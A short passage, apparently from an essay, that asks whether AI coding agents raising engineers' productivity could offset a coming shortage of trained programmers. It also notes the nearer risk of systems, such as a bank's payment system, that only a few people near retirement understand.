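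That is a shortage only if the industry still needs more than 80. If each engineer gets 1.3 times as much done, the industry needs 77 engineers if customers want no more software than before, and 154 if they want twice as much. Agents may also learn to do more of the experienced engineers' work before the missing recruits would have finished training. Programmers began using AI on a large scale only four years ago, so nobody can say with much confidence what companies will need in 2034.

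Individual systems could run into trouble much sooner. A bank may have only two people who understand its payment system, both close to retirement. The bank can't safely wait to see whether agents will be able to replace them, because training a successor could take years.
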